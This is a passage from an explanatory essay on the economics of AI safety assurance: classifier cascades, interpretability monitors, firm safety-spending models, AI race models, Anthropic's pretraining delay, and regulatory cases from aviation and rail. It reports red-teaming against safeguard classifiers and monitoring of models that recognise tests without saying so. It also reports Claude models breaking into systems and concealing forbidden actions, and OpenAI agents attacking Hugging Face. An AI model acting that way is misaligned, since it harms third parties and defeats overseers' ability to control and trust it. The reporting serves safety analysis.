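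So far there is no sign that using a probe as the first check has let more attacks through. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the cascade with a probe, compared with two in 226,000 on the single large classifier and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. These numbers are too small to rank the systems with much confidence. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four weaknesses, and finding one or none would happen by chance roughly one time in eight. Still, the results are some evidence that the fortyfold saving over the single large classifier did not make the protection much worse. One reason may be that the system judges a flagged request by combining scores from the probe and the second classifier, which tend to make different mistakes.

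According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first version's computing costs and refusals had limited where Anthropic could deploy it. Anthropic has since deployed the cheaper system with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is fairly good evidence that these problems had been the obstacle. OpenAI also uses a cascade. Its first check only determines whether a conversation is about a sensitive subject such as biology, and a more expensive model then examines those that are.

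Probes need access to the model's activations, so a bank that uses another company's model over the internet cannot add its own probe. It has to rely on the developer's probes or pay for a separate model that reads the text.

A cascade can end with human review. If the classifiers refuse 0.05 per cent of a billion daily requests and people review every refusal at $0.08, the cost is $40,000 a day, or about $15 million a year, compared with $29 billion a year for reviewing every request. The reviewers could find wrongful refusals, but they would never see a dangerous answer that both classifiers had missed. Reviewing a small random sample of the remaining traffic would give them some chance of finding one.

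### Anthropic's change of interpretability priorities

All these checks look for signs of danger without explaining why the model behaves as it does. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have long hoped to explain this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if developers could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one by one. A developer could then pay to find and remove dangerous behaviour once per model, and might spend less on checking each request.

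For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards a full explanation of neural networks by breaking a network into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts work together. On 3 December 2026, the team announced that it had moved much of its effort elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

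Most of Lindsey's reasons are about urgency. Claude models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so a monitor that only reads text may miss more. Lindsey does not cite the cost of the research as a reason. He says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are making good progress.

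Other research from the company supports his point about difficulty. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines one reason why researchers cannot read a network as they would read a program. A network has to fit a great many concepts into limited space, which can create strong connections between concepts that never occur together. These connections do nothing useful, but someone reading the network would mistake them for part of its reasoning. To identify them reliably, Turner and his colleagues trained a model with a single layer, whereas large commercial models have dozens.

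Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues describe how they turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could solve directly, with experiments to measure their progress. Two leading teams at rival companies are unlikely to have had the same budget problem, so their similar decisions suggest that the difficulty was technical. But the teams follow each other's work closely, so the second decision is not fully independent evidence.

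In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, a full explanation may be much closer than Anthropic's change of priorities suggests, but researchers would still have to work out how billions of understandable parts produce one answer.

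Technical difficulty therefore explains the change better than cost does. The seL4 proof was expensive, but the team that wrote it knew how to finish it and could estimate what a second one would cost. Nobody can make such an estimate for a full explanation of a large model, because no method is known to work. Researchers' limited time also mattered. A researcher who spends a year on the long-term goal can't investigate that year's incidents, and this became a bigger drawback as the incidents became more serious.

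The change also gives interpretability a per-use cost again, since a monitor has to run whenever the model does. The new tools vary enormously in price, and in some cases developers may not need to train a probe. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons in a model to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers.

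Translating activations into text costs far more. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped reveal cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

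After training, a monitor needs only the copy that writes the descriptions, but that copy is as large as the model it monitors. If each description takes 100 tokens, describing the activations behind every token of an answer would take 100 times as many tokens as the answer itself. A developer could do this for a few suspicious conversations, so the method would suit the second or third stage of a cascade. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models, although Lindsey warns that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

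In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly publish how well they oversee their AI agents' actions, and gave a first set of figures for Anthropic. The share of agent activity that a monitor covers would be easier to interpret alongside the monitor's detection rate, which is harder to establish. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers still know little about how well they work.

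## How much safety a firm will pay for on its own

A firm may turn down a safety practice whose benefits exceed its cost if others would bear most of the harm from an accident. Suppose a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and a practice costing $2 million a year would halve that chance. The practice would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year, so society would gain $3 million a year after paying for it. But if the firm would bear only a fifth of the harm, it would spend $2 million a year to save itself an average of $1 million, so it would decline.

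The other four-fifths of the loss is an externality. Some of it may fall on people who have no claim against the firm, and some on people who win in court but cannot collect. A company with $200 million in assets cannot pay more than $200 million, however much harm it does. The firm would break even on this practice if it bore 40 per cent of the loss, or if the price fell to $1 million.

The example assumes that the firm cares only about its average profit, knows the odds, and gains nothing else from the practice, such as customers or recruits. It also assumes that no law requires the practice. Real cases can differ on any of these points. Boeing, for example, bore a huge loss from the 737 MAX crashes. It had underestimated the danger, and bearing a larger share of the loss might not have corrected that underestimate.

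### Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent

Most firms can choose how much safety to buy, rather than all or nothing. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend on protecting its information. In their model, v is the chance of a security breach with no extra spending, L is the loss from a breach, and z is the amount spent. S(z, v) is the chance of a breach after that spending. The firm chooses z to maximise

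[v − S(z, v)]·L − z

which is the expected loss it prevents minus what it spends. Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, so the firm should stop when the last dollar prevents exactly a dollar of expected loss.

They studied two families of functions for S:

S = v/(αz + 1)^β and S = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β describe how well spending works. In both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss vL.

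The second family shows where this number comes from. For any given v, its formula is v·e^(−kz), so each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The best amount to spend is then ln(k·vL)/k, or nothing if k·vL is below 1. As a fraction of the expected loss, this is ln(x)/x, where x is k·vL. That fraction peaks at 1/e, when x equals e.

The next table applies this formula to the $1 billion accident, assuming that every $2 million spent on safety halves the remaining risk and that the firm can also spend smaller amounts.

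| Share of the loss the firm bears | Its expected loss | Best spending | Spending as a share of its expected loss | Remaining yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | $0 | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | $5 million | $1.6 million | 32% | 0.58% |
| 100% | $10 million | $3.6 million | 36% | 0.29% |

A firm that bears less than about 29 per cent of the loss spends nothing on safety, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar. Higher stakes justify more spending, but not always a larger share of the expected loss. If the accident would cost $10 billion and the firm bore all of it, the best amount to spend would be $10.2 million, only 10 per cent of the expected loss.

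The 37 per cent is therefore a ceiling, not a recommended budget. It is a share of the expected loss, so the ceiling for a firm that bears the whole $1 billion is $3.7 million, not $370 million.

The ceiling does not apply to every function. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed one that met Gordon and Loeb's general conditions and justified spending 50 per cent of the expected loss. Under slightly looser conditions, he found examples close to 100 per cent. Spending on methods that work only when complete can also exceed the ceiling. Half a proof might be worth nothing, but if a complete proof costs $9 million and would remove an entire $10 million expected loss, a firm should spend 90 per cent of that loss on it.

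In the model, a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion is also no worse than a certain loss of $10 million, although the first could bankrupt the firm. And the firm has to know how spending changes the risk, which is very hard to measure for rare failures.

### Competition among an AI provider's clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses one of Gordon and Loeb's formulas to study a market in which one company provides an AI model and several client firms compete to sell services based on it. For example, rival travel agencies might use the same model in their chatbots. A chatbot that gave customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking would damage its agency's reputation.

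The provider first decides how much safety training to give the AI model, then negotiates a fee with each client. Each client can add its own safety training before competing with the others for customers. More training reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. In the main version of the economic model, only the clients pay for accidents.

Competition gives a client an extra reason to invest in safety, because a safer chatbot lowers its costs and so lets it take business from its rivals. Most of that gain is its rivals' loss. Suppose that doubling the safety training halves the accidents, and that the clients' products are halfway between unrelated and identical. Tsoy's formulas then imply that two clients would each choose 15 per cent more safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, and that five would each choose 53 per cent more.

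But more competition can also reduce safety. With five clients instead of two, each has less business to spread the cost of training over, so under the same assumptions its level of safety is 17 per cent lower.

The provider's training makes the model safer for every client, which saves each of them from doing the same work. But the provider negotiates with clients one at a time and captures only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges flat subscriptions, captures half the benefit, and must quadruple its training to double the effect on clients' safety. It then does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the clients do some training themselves, they make up the difference until they reach the level of safety they want. The provider's underinvestment then mainly causes duplicated work, because each client pays for training that the provider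 could have paid for once.

Tsoy considers only errors smaller than catastrophes, and assumes that accident costs grow in proportion to use, remain small compared with the business, and reach the client as fines or lost reputation. A catastrophe could break all three assumptions, since it could cost far more than the client is worth. Even for small errors, firms may spend more than is best for the industry's profits but less than the public would want, because the main comparison leaves out harm to consumers that firms do not pay for.

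### Safety that buyers cannot see

An accident can hurt a client's reputation only if people notice it. A buyer who wants to avoid accidents has to judge the product before buying it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to explain what happens when buyers cannot judge quality.

Suppose customers would pay $120 a month for a safe AI service and $100 for a risky one, and safety costs the seller $15 a month per customer. If customers can tell the two apart, the seller can charge $20 more for the safe service, so safety is worth providing. If they can't, and they believe half the services are safe, they will pay $110 for any of them. A seller who drops the safety work then saves $15 and still charges $110. Once customers expect every seller to do this, the price falls to $100. Customers end up without the safe service, even though they would have paid $20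 more for it and safety would have cost only $15.

A bank choosing an AI model can compare prices and speed in an afternoon, but checking for rare failures takes a great many test requests, so the bank has to rely largely on what the developer publishes. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, but most such measures were voluntary.

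Long reports do not solve the problem if the seller writes them. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei used this to argue for letting outside evaluators into the company.

He also believes that market forces can reward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits had done this, he writes, other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it sometimes works with customers and the media too.

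This is plausible, because experienced AI researchers can judge a developer's practices better than most customers can. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and the method works best for practices that outsiders can see. A recruit can choose a company because it publishes risk reports, but can't as easily tell how carefully the company did the work behind them.

### Why rivals race

Safety work takes time, which gives companies competing to be first another reason to limit it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if everyone slowed down, but each does better by going fast whatever the others do.

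Race models usually assume that the first to arrive wins a large prize, that safety work causes delay, that no agreement binds the rivals, and that a catastrophe hurts all of them, whoever causes it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) adds the extreme assumption that second place is worth almost nothing.

The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the choice to deploy first. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and whoever deploys first has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of D for each side. Deploying first is worth 90 − 0.1D on average, and letting the rival go first is worth −0.1D. The difference is 90, whatever the value of D. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because the prize would be the same afterwards.

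This reasoning holds only if the rival will deploy anyway and its deployment will be just as dangerous. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two sides decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. If each side would lose more in a catastrophe than it could gain by being first, neither benefits from breaking an agreement to be careful. The models differ mainly on whether one side's restraint can still affect what the other does. Tan's assumption about second place also fits a struggle for military dominance better than today's AI market, where several companies with similar models all have paying customers.

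### What Gan's model adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a less extreme contest and separates the reasons for racing. Three companies each choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives researchers more time to learn how to make each new level of AI safe.

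Gan calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total risk of catastrophe, before a company will accept it. This hurdle is

N·r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. κ measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning. In Gan's main example, N is 3, r is 0.25 per cent, π is one half and κ is 0.075. At that value of κ, a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

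| Reason to avoid a month's delay | Contribution to the hurdle |
|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.25% |
| Each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50% |
| A rival may win the prize | 7.5% |
| Total | 8.25% |

If a single rule bound all three companies and maximised their joint value, only the first reason would remain, and the hurdle would be 33 times lower. In Gan's example, the companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when they race, and in 69 months with a 6 per cent chance under the common rule.

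How much of the table's extra risk comes from the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first eliminates 91 per cent of the difference between 75 and 6. If the companies first have to count all the hazard they add, removing the contest afterwards eliminates only 39 per cent of it. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the uncounted hazard strengthen each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard will accept three times as much danger for the same gain.

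These numbers illustrate how the reasons interact, but they are not measurements. The 75 per cent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result, so the 7.5 per cent is the remainder left after the other two reasons. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the contest's average share falls to 44 per cent. If the chance is below about 12 per cent, companies in the model would race that fast even without a contest. The median estimates of the risk in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, although Gan argues that the figure for a fast takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

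The model also suggests that companies can partly offset the benefit of extra safety research by putting more of their remaining computing power into capabilities. If every company had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, but it would fall further if companies did not respond in this way.

Gan is more optimistic than Tan about restraint by one company. If one of the three companies in Gan's model slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would slow somewhat too, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That is only about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve, but it is still meaningful. The results differ because each company in Gan's model adds its own danger, while in Tan's a rival takes the same risk if one company holds back.

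### Anthropic's pause commitments

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is a rough test of these models. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful AI models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

The company's case against stopping alone is similar to the one in the race models. A careful developer that stopped would fall behind, and less careful ones would determine how fast AI develops. Fudan University's summary of a report on pausing AI gives a similar reason, that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its broader safety aims. Amodei also calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely and will bring great benefits. He says Anthropic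 would stop if it no longer believed this.

Anthropic has supported a collective slowdown in AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed.

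A race model would predict the February decision. A company loses more by keeping a promise to pause as its rivals get closer, and Anthropic gave up its promise when it might have lost a great deal by keeping it. But the decision alone does not show whether the company was protecting its profits or sincerely believed that the world would be safer if it stayed in front. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, defended the second view with an example in which AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60 per cent chance if another company does, so stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. However, every company in the race can believe that its own lead makes a good outcome more likely.

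### The six-week delay

In September, Amodei argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and said that risk prevention needed time to catch up with capabilities. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January.

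Anthropic's CEO said the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. No incident had prompted the training delay, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment and related projects.

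Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports AI Futures Project modelling in which the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

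Both views may be right, because a new model could reach customers six weeks late, at a real cost in sales, while the research that leads to dangerous capabilities hardly slows. The figure of two or three days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If 100 more people working on alignment and related problems make the next model safer, the delay could do much more good than postponing dangerous capabilities by a few days would.

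Lifland expects more from another of Anthropic's promises. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the takeoff period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has so far promised the wait only as an experiment, and he suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days.

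Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the most dangerous level, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

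The delay is evidence against the simplest race models, in which no company would slow down unless its rivals did, but only weak evidence against Gan's, in which a company will accept a delay if it prevents enough danger at a low enough cost. Anthropic also had private reasons to act. Stolen weights would let a competitor offer the same model, so Anthropic would bear much of the loss itself, and in Gordon and Loeb's model firms pay to prevent losses of that kind. A reputation for caution can also attract staff and customers. It may attract investors too, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the announcement.

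OpenAI also paused training in 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the attack had forced the pause, according to Axios. This is some evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not slow the race, although the pause was temporary and did not end the race.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Rivals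 cannot easily verify a slowdown either, and a company has less reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its competitors have.

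## Regulation, liability and insurance as ways to pay for assurance

A firm that pays for safety can lose business to rivals that do not. A law can make those rivals pay too. Courts can make a firm pay for the harm it causes, and insurers can charge careless customers more.

The firm in the earlier example has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, and could halve that chance by spending $2 million a year. The table shows its average yearly cost, including the accidents it has to pay for.

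| Situation | Without the practice | With the practice |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, and the firm bears a fifth of the loss | $2 million | $3 million |
| The same, plus a mandate with a one-in-ten chance of a $20 million fine | $4 million | $3 million |
| Full liability | $10 million | $7 million |
| Full liability, insured | $12 million | $8 million |

The last row assumes that the insurer charges 20 per cent more than it expects to pay out and halves the premium for a firm that adopts the practice.

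A mandate works even if the firm would bear none of the loss, and it prevents competitors from undercutting the firm by skipping the work. But someone has to enforce it. If inspectors caught one offender in fifty instead of one in ten, the fine would add only $400,000 a year to the expected cost of breaking the rule, and the firm would break it. The regulator also has to know which practice to require.

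Liability leaves that choice to the firm, which usually knows its product better than a regulator does. Liability fails when victims cannot prove who harmed them or the firm cannot pay. If victims always won in court, a firm with $200 million in assets would still be in the first row of the table. If they won half the time, the practice would be worth its price only to a firm with at least $800 million in assets.

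The gap between private and public losses can be large even in ordinary workplaces. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the average cost of a death at work at £2,264,000, most of it the value of the lost life. Employers bear £111,200 of that, or 5 per cent. An employer who spent £1 million to prevent one death would therefore lose almost £900,000, even though society would benefit.

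Insurance can cover damages that a firm could not pay itself. But it encourages safety only if the insurer can check what its customers do, which requires some form of assurance. If the insurer cannot tell careful firms from careless ones, it charges both the same, and an insured firm then has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.

Some losses are also too rare to price. Suppose an insurer has covered 30 similar firms for ten years without an accident. By the rule of three, those 300 firm-years are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 1 per cent per firm. The right yearly premium per firm to cover a $1 billion accident could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than $10 million.

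### Graded rules for aircraft software

Aviation has kept an expensive form of assurance in use for decades by requiring the full version only where a failure could destroy the aircraft. DO-178C, the international standard for aircraft software, sorts programs into five levels. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the number of objectives at each level, which are things the developer must show with evidence, such as that the tests cover every requirement.

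| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Lines of code per person per day | Labour cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 3–12 | $75–$300 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 8–20 | $45–$113 |
| C | Major | 62 | 15–40 | $23–$60 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 25–64 | $14–$36 |
| E | None | 0 | – | – |

The output figures come from a 2009 cost study for Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic. The last column uses a rate of $900 per working day, or roughly $200,000 a year.

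Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but one takes a lot of work. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the plane is low and its wheels are up, or if the pilot presses a test button. At level C, the tests must run every line of code, and one test that sounds the alarm does that. At level B, they must also include a case in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests. A large flight-control program contains thousands of decisions like this one.

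*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software-verification tool, puts the cost of level A at about $100 a line, and at $25 million or more for a complex system. The work typically takes at least five years. Hilderman (2014), a certification consultant, gives a much smaller figure for the added cost, writing in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* that the previous version, DO-178B, raised software certification costs by 20 to 40 per cent and that DO-178C can raise them further.

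These estimates measure different things. Level A output is low partly because flight-control software is hard to write under any rules, so comparing levels overstates how much effort the rules add. Hilderman, however, works in an industry that benefits if certification looks affordable.

Grading software by the harm its failure could cause saves a lot of money. Suppose an aircraft has a million lines of code, of which 100,000 could cause a catastrophe and the rest only minor trouble. At $100 a line for level A and $25 a line for level D, the software costs $32.5 million, compared with $100 million if all of it were written to level A. Either sum is mostly a fixed cost. If the maker sells 1,000 aircraft, each $25 million of certification adds $25,000 to the price of an airliner that costs tens of millions.

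Unlike the Orange Book, the rules also bind everyone who wants to sell an airliner. Strictly, DO-178C is one accepted way of satisfying the regulator. A developer who chooses it should meet every objective for the assigned level, according to *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator, EASA.

It is not certain that the extra objectives make software safer. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) proposes an experiment in which one team would verify an existing program, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, to level D, while another took it to level C and then to B and A. Comparing the defects they found would show what each level adds. According to the paper, industry is unlikely to release data on how certified software performs in service, if such data exist at all. The paper also warns against cutting objectives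 to save money while nobody knows which ones matter.

Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues (2016), in *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations*, looked for a cheaper alternative on behalf of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. They reviewed the standards of other industries and found none better. They concluded that aircraft software was expensive but relatively free from errors. This record is good evidence for the whole aviation safety system, including pilots, maintenance and accident investigation, but weaker evidence for any one objective.

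They also report the computer scientist John Rushby's observation that every known software incident on commercial aircraft up to 2013 happened because a component's requirements were wrong, though the component met them. More testing against the same requirements would not have caught these mistakes. Grading the effort by danger also relies on someone rating the danger correctly. Boeing rated the danger of MCAS too low, and the system went into service relying on one sensor.

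Aviation rules allow some cheaper methods. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proofs. Heimdahl and colleagues write that Airbus and Dassault cut their maintenance costs this way, because after a change they could rerun the proof instead of rewriting and repeating tests. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, developers of level A software should be among the first to save money.

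### A rail safety mandate that cost twenty times its benefits

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the driver was texting. Positive train control could have prevented the crash. The system tracks each train's position and speed, and applies the brakes if the driver ignores a signal or a speed limit. Congress had already been considering a bill to require it, and the president signed the law 34 days after the crash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. The law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install the system.

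Positive train control is a safety feature rather than a form of assurance, but it shows what a mandate can do when firms have rejected something as too expensive. The railway Burlington Northern ran an early version on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1993. It worked well in tests but never spread, because of its cost and the immaturity of the technology, according to *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

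The Federal Railroad Administration, which had to write the detailed rule, estimated that over 20 years the system would cost $13.2 billion and bring safety benefits of $674 million, with future dollars discounted at 3 per cent a year. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the costs were $9.55 billion and the benefits $440 million. The costs were about 20 times the benefits at both rates.

Regulators make such comparisons by giving a money value to a "statistical life", which the U.S. Department of Transportation now sets at $14.2 million. The figure reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

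The estimated benefits were low because few people die in the accidents that the system can prevent. From 2003 to 2012, train accidents killed about ten people a year, not counting those hit at road crossings or while trespassing on the tracks, who make up 95 per cent of all rail deaths. Even at the value placed on a life today, preventing all ten deaths every year for 20 years would be worth $2.8 billion. Counting deaths alone, each life would have to be valued at $66 million for the benefits to cover the cost.

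The best argument for the mandate is probably that a ten-year average can miss a rare disaster. In 2005 a freight train in South Carolina hit another that was parked on a side track, and a derailed tank car released chlorine gas. Nine people died and 5,400 had to leave their homes. The same accident in a city could kill far more. But even if a disaster that killed 1,000 people were certain to happen without the system, preventing it would add only about $14 billion to the benefits. For the benefits to match the costs, the chance of such a disaster within 20 years would have to be nearly 90 per cent.

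GAO agreed that costs probably exceeded benefits, but it did not trust the exact figures. Some of the data were ten years old, and the regulator had not examined how well the system might work in practice or included possible business benefits. One railway, for example, thought that combining the new system with its existing software might save another 1 to 2 per cent of its fuel. Ellig, an economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, found no analysis of costs and benefits in the congressional hearings and committee reports on the law.

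Enforcing the deadline proved impossible. By 2013 only one of the four largest freight railways expected to meet it. The railways needed more than 20 new components, many of them unfinished, as well as radio frequencies and trained staff. Punishing nearly every railway in the country would have disrupted the freight and passenger traffic that the law was meant to protect. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that qualified.

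The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, that the system was running on all 57,536 miles of track that required it. The federal government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. The regulator later estimated the total cost at $14 billion, which is about $243,000 a mile.

The mandate therefore made the railways install a system they would not have installed by themselves, though five years late. In May 2015 an Amtrak train took a bend in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit and derailed, killing eight passengers, and investigators found that the system would have prevented it. But the railways and the government could probably have saved more lives by spending the same billions on crossings and fences.

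### Why US regulators rejected a child-seat rule

In the United States, a child under two may fly on a parent's lap. A safety seat would protect the child better in a crash, but the parents would have to buy another ticket. In August 2005 the FAA decided not to require safety seats for these children. Miller's news report *FAA* notes that the American Academy of Pediatrics and the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, had pushed for a requirement.

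The Federal Aviation Administration's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) sets out the reasoning. Safety seats could have saved three infants in the previous 32 years, but none in the last 17 of those, so the agency expected a rule requiring them to save at most one in the next ten. An average family flying with an infant buys 2.2 tickets and would have to buy 3.2, an increase of 45 per cent. Some families would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

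The agency assumed that a third of families would switch to driving on trips of under 500 miles, and 5 per cent on trips of 1,000 to 1,500 miles. Over ten years, that would shift 11.3 million of 80 million family trips to driving and add 6.4 billion miles of road travel. At 11.3 deaths per billion miles, 72 more people would die.

The figure of 72 depends on the share of families who would switch, which nobody had measured, and the NTSB thought earlier estimates of this kind were too high. The conclusion is much less sensitive to that share. The agency's figures have 14 per cent of families switching, but if only one family in 500 did, the extra road deaths would still cancel the one life saved. A University of Washington study (2003) put the break-even point much higher, at 5 to 10 per cent of families. It used an older estimate of five lives saved per decade and compared it with deaths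 among young children in cars rather than everyone on the road.

Supporters of a rule suggested that airlines spread the cost over all passengers. Infants make up about 1 per cent of people on board, so each ticket would cost roughly 1 per cent more. That would be fairer to parents, but the higher fares would lead some passengers to drive instead, and even a small share of all passengers might be a lot of people.

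The rule would have failed an ordinary cost-benefit test even if every family had kept flying. At an assumed $200 a ticket, seats for 80 million infants would cost $16 billion, more than 1,000 times the value of one statistical life. This overstates the cost because some of those seats would otherwise have flown empty, though planes were already 83 per cent full.

### How Britain weighs cost against risk

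British law can require employers to spend more on reducing a risk than the reduction is worth. They must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable", a phrase the Court of Appeal explained in 1949 in a case about a death in a coal mine. According to the judgment, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may refuse to remove it only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

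UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a summary for pipeline operators, turns this into a formula. A firm may refuse a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > DF

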